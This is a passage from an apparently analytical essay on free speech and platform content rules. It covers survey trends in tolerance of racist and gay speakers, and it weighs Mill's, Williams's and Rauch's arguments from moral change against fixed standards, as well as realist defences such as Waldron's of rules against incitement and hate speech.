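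Liberals and conservatives both tolerated some kinds of speech more than others, rather than applying a simple rule that everyone may speak. On a 100-point tolerance scale, liberals scored 29 points below conservatives for speech offensive to minorities, 13 points below for right-wing speech unrelated to race, and 21 points above for left-wing speech. Liberals treated left-wing and non-racial right-wing speech almost alike, but were more than 20 points less tolerant of speech offensive to minorities. Conservatives tolerated both kinds of right-wing speech, but were more than 20 points less tolerant of left-wing speech.

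The intolerance also extends to fairly ordinary opinions. In surveys of California voters in 2016 and 2020, researchers described a speaker invited by a public university and asked whether the event should go ahead. One speaker criticised affirmative action in admissions, and another said that people should not automatically believe women who accuse men of sexual harassment. Barely more than half of the voters would have let any of the moderate speakers talk, and only slightly fewer would have allowed speakers with extreme views. Liberals were less tolerant than conservatives of nine of the ten speakers, including some who insulted white people or the Catholic Church.

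National averages again obscure a difference between Black and white Americans. Tolerance of racist speech has fallen markedly only among white Americans. Black Americans had always been less tolerant of it, and in the youngest generations the two groups now give similar answers. The apparently new national standard is partly one that many Black Americans already held.

Peter Levine, who studies civic life at Tufts University, read the same survey differently in a July 2020 post, *there has been no decrease in toleration of differences*. He found no significant change between 1976 and 2018 in willingness to let a racist speak. The 2018 figure was the lowest so far, but he judged it to be within the margin of error. People on the left were somewhat more tolerant than average over the whole period. With the 2021 and 2022 data, Levine found a marked drop that came entirely from people on the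 left, and he attributed it to recent antiracist movements.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because average tolerance can stay flat while the generations that make it up change. In the 1970s and 1980s, most of the people who died were from the least tolerant cohorts, and the more tolerant boomers who replaced them raised the average. Later, the young adults entering the survey were less tolerant of racists than the boomers were, which held the average down. Levine also looked only at the question about a speech, while Chong and colleagues included the teaching post and the library book. The drop after 2018 came too quickly for generational replacement to explain. If it is real, many adults changed their minds within a few years.

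### Fixed groups and least-liked groups

Critics have long doubted that these questions measure tolerance, because people can only tolerate what they object to. Someone who sees nothing wrong with being gay shows no tolerance by letting a gay person speak. In 1979 the political scientists John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus argued that Americans had not become more tolerant since the 1950s but only objected less to communists and atheists. Stevens (2018), in *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3*, describes their alternative, in which researchers show people a list of unpopular groups, ask which one they like least, and then ask what that group should be allowed to do. These surveys usually find that large majorities would restrict the group they dislike most.

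Davis defended the use of fixed groups. If the answers merely measured sympathy for the speaker, people with racist attitudes should have been the most willing to let the racist speak, but they were less willing than others. Answers to the fifteen questions were also correlated, so people who would silence one speaker tended to want to silence the rest. This is good evidence that something like general tolerance existed up to 2006, but it doesn't show that the whole rise was a rise in tolerance. For the gay speaker, most of it probably wasn't, because approval of same-sex relationships was rising steeply in the same years. Chong and colleagues left the questions about gay speakers out of their analysis because even many conservatives now accept gay people.

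Mutz (2023), in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, surveyed a national panel four times between February 2020 and October 2022 using the least-liked method. People chose the group they liked least from a list of eighteen, nine on each side of politics, and answered six questions about it, including whether the government should make social media companies censor its posts. In the last round, half chose a racist group (65% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans). Democrats were less tolerant than independents of the group they had chosen, whether or not it was racist. Mutz therefore doubts that racist speech is a special exception and suggests that people who make one exception find it easier to make others.

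Mutz's method is better for measuring whether people tolerate views they hate. The 2021 experiment is stronger on whether racist speech is a special case, because it assigned the kind of speech at random. The Democrats who chose a non-racist group in Mutz's survey were a minority and may differ from other Democrats in many ways. Four rounds in under three years also cannot show whether intolerance spread from one group to another. Nobody has asked the least-liked questions regularly since the 1970s, so the long-term trend in that kind of tolerance is unknown.

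### How a category can widen

Two proposals try to explain how a standard might move all the way from "people may not say racist things" to "people may not criticise affirmative action". In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists' concepts of harm had expanded since about the 1970s. His six examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice, each of which had come to cover new kinds of case as well as milder ones. Bullying once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Researchers later applied the word to adults at work and to messages online, and some relaxed the requirements that the behaviour be repeated or intended. Prejudice once meant open hostility and came to include unconscious bias and slights that the speaker never noticed.

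Haslam thought the most likely cause was a growing sensitivity to harm. He did not think the expansion was entirely bad, because it can draw attention to real suffering. His evidence came from psychologists' definitions and does not measure how ordinary people use the terms. If public usage has also broadened, a rule against bullying may forbid more each decade even if its wording stays the same.

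David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that a category can widen without any change in people's values. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some people, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For others, that share began to fall after 200 trials and eventually reached 6%. By the end, people in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or had told them to be consistent and paid them for it. In a version where blue dots became more common, people narrowed the category.

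Further experiments tested judgments closer to moral ones. People who viewed a series of 800 computer-generated faces began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. People who reviewed a series of 240 research proposals, as if they sat on an ethics committee, began to reject ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare. By analogy, if open racism became rare, people might start to find racism in remarks that once seemed innocuous, and believe the problem was as bad as ever.

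The experiments are convincing about dots and faces, but they fit the survey record rather poorly. Levari and colleagues watched individuals change within a single session, while Chong and colleagues found little change within generations up to 2018 and a great deal between them. Young adults who never saw the frequent racism of 1960 have no earlier category to widen. The experiments also don't explain the later drop in 2020 and 2021, when the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed had made racism more conspicuous, because they suggest a category should shrink when its examples become more common. Haslam's account, in which experts and universities spread wider definitions, better fits the pattern by age and education. Chong and colleagues similarly propose that people learn new norms from elites and peers, but they did not observe that learning directly.

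### A new standard or an old one applied to new groups

Suppose a man in 1954 would have stopped a communist from speaking, and his granddaughter in 2024 would stop a white supremacist. Perhaps both believe that people may not spread dangerous ideas, and they disagree only about which ideas are dangerous. Or perhaps she believes that nobody may publicly degrade a group of people, a standard he never held.

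Much evidence supports the idea of a shared standard. Stouffer concluded that a sense of threat was one of the main reasons people wanted to restrict a group, and NORC still finds less support for the civil liberties of groups that seem more threatening or extreme. The groups people fear have changed, from communists in the 1950s to racist groups now. *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Strimling and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect opinion to move this way. In its model, arguments about harm and fairness persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. Positions with better harm and fairness arguments should therefore gain support among both groups, and gain it faster the larger their advantage in those arguments.

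Strimling and colleagues compared 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues with people's judgments of which kinds of argument supported each side. Positions that had stronger support from arguments about harm and fairness than their opposing positions were more popular among liberals and gained support over time among both liberals and conservatives. A larger advantage predicted faster gains, and support for gay rights grew especially fast. One weakness is that the judgments about arguments came from people living now, after most of the change. People who accept gay couples may find arguments about harm to those couples more natural than their grandparents did, so some of the match may exist because people's opinions shaped their judgments about the arguments.

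The theory explains the gay speaker well, because there is an obvious argument that silencing him is unfair and it is hard to say whom his speech would harm. With the racist speaker, one side can argue that his speech harms Black people, and the other that it is unfair to silence anyone for an opinion. According to the theory, opinion should move slowly when both sides have such arguments, and for forty years it did.

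Chong and colleagues' strongest evidence for a new standard concerns people who believe in racial equality. In older generations, those who attributed racial inequality to discrimination were more willing than others to let a racist speak, but in younger generations they are less willing. Since the older egalitarians also cared about Black people's equality, a change in views about race cannot be the whole explanation. People have also changed how they connect equality to speech. The traditional argument for restricting speech was that it threatened disorder, and the newer one is that degrading speech undermines people's equal standing. The Californian liberals who would also have cancelled speakers who insulted white people or Catholics seem to be applying a general rule against demeaning people for their identity.

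A defender of the shared standard can reply that the younger egalitarians have learned that racist speech does more damage than their elders believed. On this view, their factual beliefs changed but their concern with harm did not. The General Social Survey cannot settle this, because its questions cover whether the racist should be allowed to speak, not how much damage people think he would do. Much also depends on what counts as harm. The granddaughter's standard is new if harm means only violence, but if harm includes humiliation, it may be an old standard that people had rarely applied on behalf of Black Americans.

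The two trends probably have different causes. Tolerance of gay speakers rose mainly because people changed their minds about homosexuality, including whether it was an illness or a danger, while the rule they used to judge speech stayed fairly stable. Tolerance of racist speakers fell at least partly because a rule about speech changed, as younger and more liberal people gave equality more weight relative to free speech.

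### What the surveys leave out

Answers depend heavily on wording. In the 1994 General Social Survey, 65% of one group agreed that people should be free to express opinions offensive to other religious or racial groups. In another group, only 45% disagreed that people should *not* be free to do so. This twenty-point difference is larger than the fall in tolerance of the racist speaker since 1976.

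The survey questions also do not distinguish banning a speech from refusing to provide a platform for it. Levine opposes government censorship but would not want his university or congregation to sponsor a speech on Black inferiority, so he is unsure how he would answer. The surveys also measure what speech people would allow, not what they feel free to say themselves. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who felt less free to speak their minds than they used to rose from 13% in 1954 to 46% in 2020. Black Americans felt less free than white Americans in 1987, but by 2022 white Americans felt less free than Black Americans by about 20 points.

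Almost all of this evidence is American. Chong and colleagues suggest that many American liberals are moving closer to a European norm that excludes hate speech. If so, part of what looks like a new standard is new only in America. The recent decline also extends beyond speech against minorities. The Future of Free Speech surveyed 33 countries in 2021 and 2024 and found that, among young Americans, support for allowing speech in favour of gay and transgender people fell by 20 points and support for allowing insults to the flag fell from 71% to 43%. Only Japan and Israel had a larger overall decline in support for free speech than the United States, so a company with users in all 33 countries would be wrong to treat the American trend as global.

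## The argument from moral change against fixed content standards

In 1920 a Mississippi writer could go to jail for defending marriages that nearly all Americans now approve of. Many people who know this history conclude that platforms should not turn today's moral convictions into lasting rules about speech. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Past majorities were sure of their moral standards, and they suppressed speech that they should have allowed.
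2. We have no better reason to trust our confidence than they had to trust theirs.
3. So we are probably condemning some speech now that we should allow.
4. A fixed content standard would go on suppressing that speech and would make the mistake harder to discover.
5. Therefore platforms should not enforce fixed content standards.

The classic source for this argument is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that "ages are no more infallible than individuals" and that every age has held opinions that later ages found "not only false but absurd". He thought censors did the most damage when they called an opinion immoral, because people then "commit those dreadful mistakes, which excite the astonishment and horror of posterity".

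People who make this argument usually fail to distinguish three claims: that anyone who silences an opinion claims to be infallible, that majorities have a poor record, and that whoever holds power writes the rules. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

### Mill on infallibility

Mill argued from human fallibility rather than from statistics about the past. In his view, someone who refuses to hear an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his own certainty as absolute, which no human being is entitled to do. Mill observed that most people admit they make mistakes, but few suspect the opinions they feel surest of. People who distrust their own judgment rely instead on "the world", by which they mean their party, church or class. He added that they are never troubled by the thought that the same accident that made them Anglicans in London would have made them Buddhists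 in Peking.

According to the philosopher Brendan Larvor, in *On Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, Mill argues from two premises, that people are fallible and that they are corrigible, meaning that experience and criticism can improve their opinions. The argument depends on the second premise, because if discussion never improved anyone's opinions, people's mistakes would be no reason to allow it. For Mill, people have good reason to trust a belief when critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed, so a censor who silences the critics removes the best reason for trusting the belief he wants to protect.

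Mill's examples are of censors who meant well. An Athenian court put Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young, and Mill thought the judges honestly believed him guilty. His more troubling example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the gentlest ruler of the ancient world. Mill thought Marcus's writings came close to the teachings of Christ, yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians. He believed that the old religion held society together and that the new one would dissolve it, which is close to the reason Patrick Devlin later gave for punishing gay men. Historians disagree about how far Marcus was personally responsible, but Mill's argument requires only that humane and intelligent people can persecute in good faith.

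Mill also raised an objection to his own argument. Governments levy bad taxes and fight unjust wars, and nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. By the same reasoning, they should be able to ban opinions they sincerely think dangerous and accept that they will sometimes be wrong. Mill replied that acting on an opinion that has survived open criticism is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent the criticism. A government can raise a tax while its opponents go on attacking the tax in the newspapers.

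A modern rule-writer might answer that she does not claim to be infallible. She is 99% sure that a view is false, thinks it does great harm, and removes it on the balance of risks. Mill would say that her confidence is irrelevant, because he objects to "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side. This is a fair reply, but it changes the argument, because the complaint is now that censors damage the process by which everyone, including them, could discover a mistake, rather than that they are arrogant.

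The damage a platform does to that process depends on its size. When Facebook deletes a post against racial equality, its author can still publish a book or use another website, so the case for equality remains open to challenge. But Mill would not have exempted companies. He denied that the people may coerce opinion "either by themselves or by their government", and he thought that social penalties silenced more people in England than the law did. He wrote that a man might as well be in prison as shut out from earning his living. A platform that most of a country uses can impose a social penalty of that kind.

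Platforms usually say that they remove speech because it is harmful, whether or not it is false. Mill also anticipated this, arguing that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and that people need to hear both sides of that question too. His argument applies well to the claim that arguing against same-sex marriage harms gay people. It has much less force against a rule on slurs, because a slur contains no proposition that anyone could refute or learn from. Mill was defending opinions, and much of what Meta's policy forbids, such as comparing people to insects, is barely an opinion, though the policy also forbids calls for segregation, which do express one.

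### The historical induction

A different argument is that past majorities were often confident and wrong about morals, and we are in much the same position, so we are probably wrong about something too. The philosopher Evan Williams has developed this idea furthest. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that modern Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. By a catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many ordinary members of society share responsibility.

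Williams observes that nearly every other society discriminated against people, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners with a clear conscience. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it naive to assume that this one generation got everything right.

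He also argues from probability. Suppose a woman is 95% sure of each of fifteen independent judgments, for example that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, or that American imprisonment rates are not. The probability that all fifteen are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is wrong, even though she has good grounds for each.

Williams does not discuss platforms, but the same calculation applies to their rules. If a company has thirty separate prohibitions and its staff are 95% sure of each, the chance that all thirty are right is about 21%, assuming that the errors are independent. The staff should therefore expect at least one rule to be wrong. That is not a reason to drop any particular rule, because they don't know which one is wrong and are still 95% sure of each. The 95% figure also won't fit every rule. The staff may be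 far surer that it is wrong to call for a lynching than that it is wrong to mock someone's accent.

The induction also depends on which past judgments we count. Williams says he is not a historian and that his account of the record is largely his own impression. People remember the bans that now look shameful but seldom recall that the same majorities rightly condemned perjury and blackmail. I know of no count of how many past rules about speech now look mistaken.

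 Without one, the record is good evidence that some present rule is mistaken and weak evidence against any rule in particular.

Williams does not recommend that societies stop enforcing their morals. He rejects a policy of doing as little as possible, because a society can also do wrong by failing to act. It can punish criminals too leniently, for example, or fight too few wars. He wants societies to get better at finding their mistakes and quicker at correcting them. He warns against laws that bind later generations, such as the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Congress passed it in 1861, but the states never ratified it. He prefers sunset clauses, which end a policy automatically unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. If he is right, platforms should make their rules easy to change, but it does not follow that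 they should have no rules.

A mistaken speech rule would seldom be a catastrophe in Williams's sense, since losing a post is far less serious than slavery. But such a rule can prolong a catastrophe by silencing the people who would have exposed it, as the Mississippi act threatened to do to critics of segregation. Williams therefore wants a marketplace of ideas in which good ideas beat bad ones, but he fears that his society lacks one because so many voters and legislators still reject evolution or believe that vaccines cause autism. A company could cite the same fear to justify removing falsehoods.

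### Who writes the rules

In *Kindly Inquisitors, Revisited*, the American journalist Jonathan Rauch (2013) worries more about who will be in charge than about the limits of human knowledge. He recalls growing up gay in the 1960s and 1970s, when the government refused to employ gay people, the police arrested them in their own homes, and psychiatrists called them sick. Nobody proposed a hate-speech law to protect them. "Any hate-speech law which might have passed would have targeted gay people," he writes, and its sponsors would have talked about defending children.

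Rauch generalises from this that a minority in a democracy seldom gets fair legal protection until the majority supports it. While most people despise a group, they will not pass a law to protect it, and by the time they are willing to, they already punish bigots socially and hardly need the law. He concludes that laws against hate almost always result from tolerance and seldom cause it.

A good deal of evidence, including Section 28 and similar laws in Russia and Hungary, supports him on whom speech restrictions target. Rauch also quotes the Hungarian scholar Miklós Haraszti, who finds that most new speech bans target speech that worries a country's ruling parties. David Goldberger, the Jewish lawyer who defended neo-Nazis' right to march in Skokie, Illinois, had the same concern. Sapir's *Censorship Won't Help the Jews* (2026) quotes his view that free speech "would be meaningless if the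 government could pick and choose" who has it.

The claim that protection always comes late is less secure. Hollywood told producers to drop slurs against Black people in 1939, when most white Americans were far from accepting racial equality, and the studios ended their ban on interracial couples decades before most Americans approved of such marriages. Rauch is writing about elected legislatures, whereas users cannot vote out a company's managers. A company can therefore move ahead of majority opinion, but it can also give in to an owner, an advertiser or a government that few of its users support.

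Control over speech can also pass quickly from one side to the other. Persuasion, an online magazine, points out that FIRE, an American free-speech group known for fighting progressive speech codes, now opposes the Trump administration's attempts to silence its critics. So does Rauch. James Kirchick, who has written a history of gay Washington, told FIRE's *So to Speak* podcast that movements often lose their commitment to free speech once they gain power, and he thinks the gay rights movement has.

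However, the right to free speech at first belonged to political elites, and women and minorities often did not have it, as The Nation (2026) notes in its review of a history by Fara Dabhoiwala. E. R. Franklin, for example, was sentenced to the chain gang for handing out a magazine. This is a reason to extend the right to everyone, as Rauch would agree, but it also makes his account of free speech as the natural ally of minorities slightly too simple.

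### Frank Kameny's campaign

Rauch's main evidence is the career of Frank Kameny. In 1957 the US Army Map Service fired Kameny, an astronomer with a Harvard doctorate, after learning that he was gay. Thousands of others had lost government jobs for the same reason and had left without protest. Kameny appealed to the Civil Service Commission and to Congress, and then wrote his own brief to the Supreme Court. He told the justices that he had fought the Germans with bullets and that now "it is ironically necessary that he fight the Americans, with words". The Court declined to hear the case.

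Frank Kameny had many setbacks. The FBI watched the gay rights group he helped to start in Washington, his campaign against the city's sodomy law, begun in 1963, took three decades to succeed, and he lost a race for Congress in 1971. But in 1965 he led some of the first gay rights pickets, outside the White House and at Independence Hall in Philadelphia, where the marchers dressed formally and carried signs such as "Denial of equality of opportunity is immoral." He and other activists also pressed psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness. In 2009 the Office of Personnel Management, the successor to the Civil Service Commission that had turned him down, formally apologised to him under an openly gay director.

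Rauch argues that Kameny won because both he and his opponents could argue in public. Most people who hated gay men had been told lies about them. Around 1970, according to Kirchick, some 70% of Americans thought gay men were a danger to children. Activists needed people to voice those beliefs openly so they could refute them, and Rauch thinks that public enemies such as the preacher Jerry Falwell helped them rally supporters and educate everyone else. A ban on anti-gay speech would have made the work of changing minds look finished when it had barely begun. Rauch told FIRE's *So to Speak* podcast that hate-speech laws are like trying to cure global warming by breaking thermometers.

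The gay rights movement's success is strong evidence that a despised minority can win without hate-speech laws, since there were none. It is weaker evidence that such laws would have slowed the change, because nobody can rerun the period with them in place, and one movement can't establish whether debate generally reduces prejudice. Kameny depended directly on his own freedom to speak, while his opponents' freedom to abuse him helped him only indirectly, if at all. A platform could protect speech like Kameny's, let someone like Falwell argue that homosexuality is sinful, and still remove slurs.

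### Ideas that people know to be false

Rauch takes seriously the objection that some questions are closed, which he phrases as "Fallibilism is all well and good, but come on". Historians have established that the Holocaust happened, and *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which purports to be a Jewish plan for world domination, is a proven fraud. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a related argument about racial equality.

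Rauch answers that letting people promote the *Protocols* is still useful, because "[w]e cannot fight hate and fraud without seeing them and debunking them." He thinks schools and professions should not treat debunked claims as knowledge, but people should remain free to state them as opinions. In the podcast he applies this to Holocaust denial and to the idea that homosexuality is a curable disease, and remarks that, as a gay Jew, he does not enjoy it.

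This answer no longer depends on moral change or on the chance that we are wrong, so someone can accept it without doubting the Holocaust. Rauch predicts that lies do less harm in the open than in hiding, which could be true in one country or on one platform and false in another. His distinction between opinion and accepted knowledge also gives platforms more room to act than he may intend. A company could leave a denier's post up but refuse to recommend it, much as a school keeps Holocaust denial out of the history syllabus.

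Rauch also acknowledges that the policy causes pain. In a passage of *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993) quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he writes that to advance knowledge "we must inflict suffering on others."

### Whether the argument presupposes moral knowledge

The first premise is that past majorities suppressed speech they *should* have allowed. Anyone who asserts this is making a moral judgment and presumably thinks it is correct. If we know nothing about right and wrong, we know only that Mississippi's legislators disagreed with us, not that they were wrong. Williams accepts this openly and addresses his paper to "fellow moral realists". A relativist would have to reformulate the premise.

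The best reply is that a person can know some things and still have reason to doubt others. A proofreader who has found forty misprints in a manuscript is sure about those forty and therefore suspects that there are more. Rauch adds that the doubt can belong to institutions, and asks individuals only to accept what spiked's *Everything should be open to question* (2014) quotes him as calling "a social system that is based on doubt". Some reviewers found his position muddled, and The Mises Review's *The Skeptic As Inquisitor* (1995) called it a "confused defense of skepticism", but this part of it seems sound. It also fits Kameny, who was not a sceptic. He said in 1972 that if he and society still differed after he had taken a second look, "then I am right and society is wrong".

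But to show that the Mississippi act was a moral mistake about marriage, one has to explain why, and the natural explanation is that Black and white people are equals. A platform that bans calls for segregation relies on the same principle. So anyone who uses the act to cast doubt on every present moral standard also casts doubt on the principle they used to identify the mistake. The historical argument is therefore weak against rules that protect racial equality, but much stronger against rules on questions where that principle gives no clear answer, such as what schools should teach about gender.

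A follower of Mill can avoid some of this difficulty by saying that the legislators would have been wrong to ban the argument even if they had been right about marriage, because nobody should be the judge in his own case. But he still relies on the moral claim that it is wrong to deprive other people of the chance to correct their errors, and he can no longer treat the change in opinion about marriage as his main evidence.

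### Incitement to murder

If the possibility of error alone were enough to rule out fixed moral standards, it would also rule out a ban on urging people to commit murder, and a platform would have to host a call for a named man's death. Mill almost invites this objection when he complains about people who accept the arguments for free discussion but object to pushing them "to an extreme".

Yet Mill sets a limit of his own in the next chapter. A man may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish him for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The limit fits his reasons, because the mob, unlike newspaper readers, has no time to hear a reply. The punishment depends on the circumstances, as in the Rabat Plan's test, and the opinion can still circulate elsewhere.

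Mill's corn dealer example does not cover every case. A post that says all members of some group deserve to die isn't addressed to a crowd on the spot, and a reader may act on it months later in another country. To justify removing it, Mill's followers have to weigh the risk of removing it by mistake against the risk that it leads to a killing. A platform can restore a post, but a killing can't be undone, and the chance that later generations will see merit in it is negligible.

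James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and one of Mill's fiercest critics, rejected any simple principle of liberty and wanted people to compare the advantages of compulsion and freedom case by case, according to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993). The legal scholar Robert Post reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Unfortunate Consequences of a Misguided Free Speech Principle* (2024), he argues that speech has no value in the abstract, only the value of the social practice in which it takes place, so a rule that suits a seminar may not suit a courtroom.

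A defender of the argument who accepts weighing must give up the conclusion that platforms should enforce no fixed standards, but can keep a strong presumption against banning opinions. On that view, a platform may permanently forbid calls for violence. Calls for discrimination remain a hard case, because someone who argues that gay people should not teach is urging discrimination and also stating an opinion that others can answer.

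### Change in the other direction

Most of the familiar examples are of majorities that banned too much, but past majorities also allowed too much, at least by the standards of people who now condemn racist speech. The legislators who made it a crime to argue for intermarriage left people free to argue that Black people were inferior. Americans have become less willing to let a racist give a speech, and many of those now unwilling would say that the earlier tolerance was the mistake. Even if we can infer from this history that present rules are probably wrong somewhere, we can't infer whether they are too strict or too lax. Williams's remark that there is often no morally safe option applies to content rules as well.

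The best reply comes from Mill's idea of corrigibility. A society can more easily discover that it has allowed too much speech than that it has banned too much. Critics of racist speech can still speak when a society allows it, and in the United States they eventually persuaded a great many people. A mistaken ban may silence the people who would have pointed out the error. Mill did not believe that truth always wins in the end. He called that belief a pleasant falsehood and noted that the authorities had put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. If bans can work for centuries, wrongly banning speech is more dangerous than wrongly allowing it.

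The reply works only if the targets of hateful speech can still answer it. Suppose a network allows racial abuse and most of its Black users leave. Nobody has banned them, but the discussion has lost the people best placed to correct it, and the asymmetry disappears. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Kameny's example cannot settle it, because Rauch himself says that most people are not Kamenys.

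Opponents of fixed standards also have to say what should replace them. One option is to have fewer rules, which Mill and Rauch want. Another is to keep the rules and update them as opinion changes, but Mill thought coercion in line with public opinion was as bad as coercion against it, or worse. The appeals judges who ruled against *ONE* in 1957 followed current opinion when they applied "today's moral dictionary" to a story about two women. A platform that did the same country by country would have to take down a gay couple's wedding photographs wherever most people disapproved of them. A fixed rule protecting such photographs would prevent this.

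## The claim that hate and incitement are objectively wrong

Moral realists think a speech rule can rest on moral facts that don't depend on public opinion. If stirring up racial hatred is wrong whatever people think of it, a shift in opinion gives a platform no more reason to reconsider its ban than it gives a town to reconsider its rule against arson.

Realists can also explain how a minority can be right when its society disagrees, which is difficult for their opponents. When a mob beat E. R. Franklin for handing out *The Crisis*, the state's leading officials took the mob's side. If a society's standards determine what is right, the few people who defended Franklin were mistaken until enough of their neighbours agreed with them. Realists say the defenders were right all along, and that later majorities recognised this rather than making it true.

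The claim that incitement is objectively wrong is much easier to defend than the claim that hate is. Both depend on some moral claims being secure enough to base a rule on.

### Moral fixed points

In *The moral fixed points*, the philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau (2014) list ten moral claims that they think nobody could reject while still thinking competently about morality. The list includes the claims that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation, to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and to impose severe burdens on people simply because of their physical appearance. Each claim is "pro tanto", which means that there is always a moral reason against the act, though other reasons might outweigh it. The claims also apply only to beings like us, who die, feel pain and have friends. If people came back to life shortly after someone killed them, killing might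 not be wrong.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that these claims are conceptual truths, true because of what their concepts are. Anyone who thinks a bachelor can have a wife has not grasped what a bachelor is. Similarly, they think, anyone who sees nothing wrong with slaughter for fun does not fully grasp what wrongness is. They give four signs of a conceptual truth: it is necessarily true if it is true at all, it helps to define its subject, people who understand it find its denial bewildering, and they can know it by thinking alone.

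Someone can have this defect without being stupid or even confused. They may lack the concept of wrongness, or think it does not cover what is done to an "out group" such as a conquered people. Or they may understand the concept but be unable to admit what follows from it. One example is Hermann Göring, who justified mass killing by his love of the German people.

The out-group case matters most for a dispute about racial hatred. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that almost everyone, across times and cultures, has endorsed the fixed points. The Roman crowds who enjoyed watching gladiators die are an exception, but probably few of those spectators thought it was acceptable to kill a Roman citizen for fun. They did not apply the same rule to slaves and captives. Racists usually make the same mistake, since they condemn murder but deny that the rule against it fully protects the people they hate.

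Cuneo and Shafer-Landau do not include "Inciting violence against people for their race is wrong" among their ten claims, but they say the list is incomplete. A good case for adding it starts from their claim about physical appearance. If it is wrong to burden people severely just because of how they look, it is surely wrong to urge a crowd to do so, and denying this would cause the same sort of bewilderment as denying a claim on the list.

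The difficulty is the word "simply", because people who incite racial violence almost never say that they want their victims hurt simply for being Black or Jewish. They say that the group murders children or is plotting against the nation, and they could accept all ten fixed points and still give the same speeches. The claim is a plausible fixed point if it means that race alone is never a reason to attack anyone, but that isn't enough to condemn the usual propagandist. Condemning him also requires the fact that the accusations are nearly always false, and the principle that nobody deserves punishment for what other members of their race have done. That principle is very hard to deny, but whole societies have ignored it.

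Other philosophers doubt that the fixed points are conceptual truths. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, discusses error theorists, who understand moral language much as realists do but reject the fixed points because they don't believe that moral facts exist. Ingram thinks this reasoning is perfectly respectable, so it isn't enough to accuse error theorists of missing what their own concepts imply. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, argue that our concepts establish at most that *if* anything is wrong, slaughter for recreation is wrong. They compare the fixed points to the claim that God rewards benevolence. A Christian may think this claim essential to Christianity, but it can be true only if God exists, which no analysis of concepts will establish.

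This is a strong objection to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's theory, but it matters little to the dispute about platforms. Those who call the Mississippi act wrong have already made a moral judgment, so they can hardly refuse to say that inciting a massacre is wrong. Error theorists can refuse to say so, but then they also have to give up the complaint that censorship is wrong.

### How incitement inherits its wrongness

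It is wrong to attack people because of their race. Someone who urges an audience to do so, when the audience may act, is trying to bring about that wrong or knowingly making it more likely, and doing either without a very good justification is also wrong. The judgment that such incitement is wrong is therefore as objective as the judgment about the attack, and the argument does not depend on any view about dignity, offence or the purpose of free speech.

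Howard considers speech that encourages violence against innocent people wrong even if no attack follows, because it puts people in danger, as a drunk driver does even if he gets home safely. But incitement to violence is not always wrong, because violence is sometimes justified. The Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto who called on others to take up arms in 1943 were right to do so.

The standard against incitement dates back at least to 1732, when an English court dealt with a man named Osborne, who had published a pamphlet claiming that Jews newly arrived from Portugal had burned a woman and her baby because the father was a Christian. The defence objected that the charge was too general to injure any particular person. According to one report, the court agreed that it was too general for libel but thought it should not go unpunished, because it incited a mob to destroy "a whole Set of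 People". Other reports class the offence as criminal libel but also stress the threat to public order. Waldron's *Dignity and Defamation* uses the case as a precedent for punishing attacks on groups. The case is also evidence about moral change, because the judges condemned the pamphlet even though English law denied Jews equality and kept them out of Parliament for more than a century afterwards.

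### Waldron on dignity and assurance

Most hate speech does not urge anyone to do anything. If a shopkeeper puts up a poster depicting Black people as apes and no one is likely to act on it, the argument from incitement does not apply. Waldron offers a different account of what is wrong with such a poster. He defends the hate speech laws of Europe and Canada without relying on any claim that they reduce violence or make bigots more tolerant.

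His account begins with dignity, by which he means a person's basic standing as an equal member of society. Dignity in the philosophical sense belongs to every human being and no law can remove it, but social standing needs other people to uphold it, through laws and the way they treat one another.

Waldron then describes three ways to attack that standing in public. One is to accuse a whole group of crime, as a Chicago leaflet did when it warned of the "rapes, robberies, knives, guns and marijuana" of Black people. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the man behind it. Another is to depict people as animals. Waldron recalls a man who was tried in England in the late 1970s and sent to prison for covering the streets of Leamington Spa with posters like the shopkeeper's. A third is to put up a notice such as "Christians only". When the Anti-Defamation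 League campaigned against such notices in America, it objected to the signs as well as the exclusion, because Jews would have to live surrounded by the signs.

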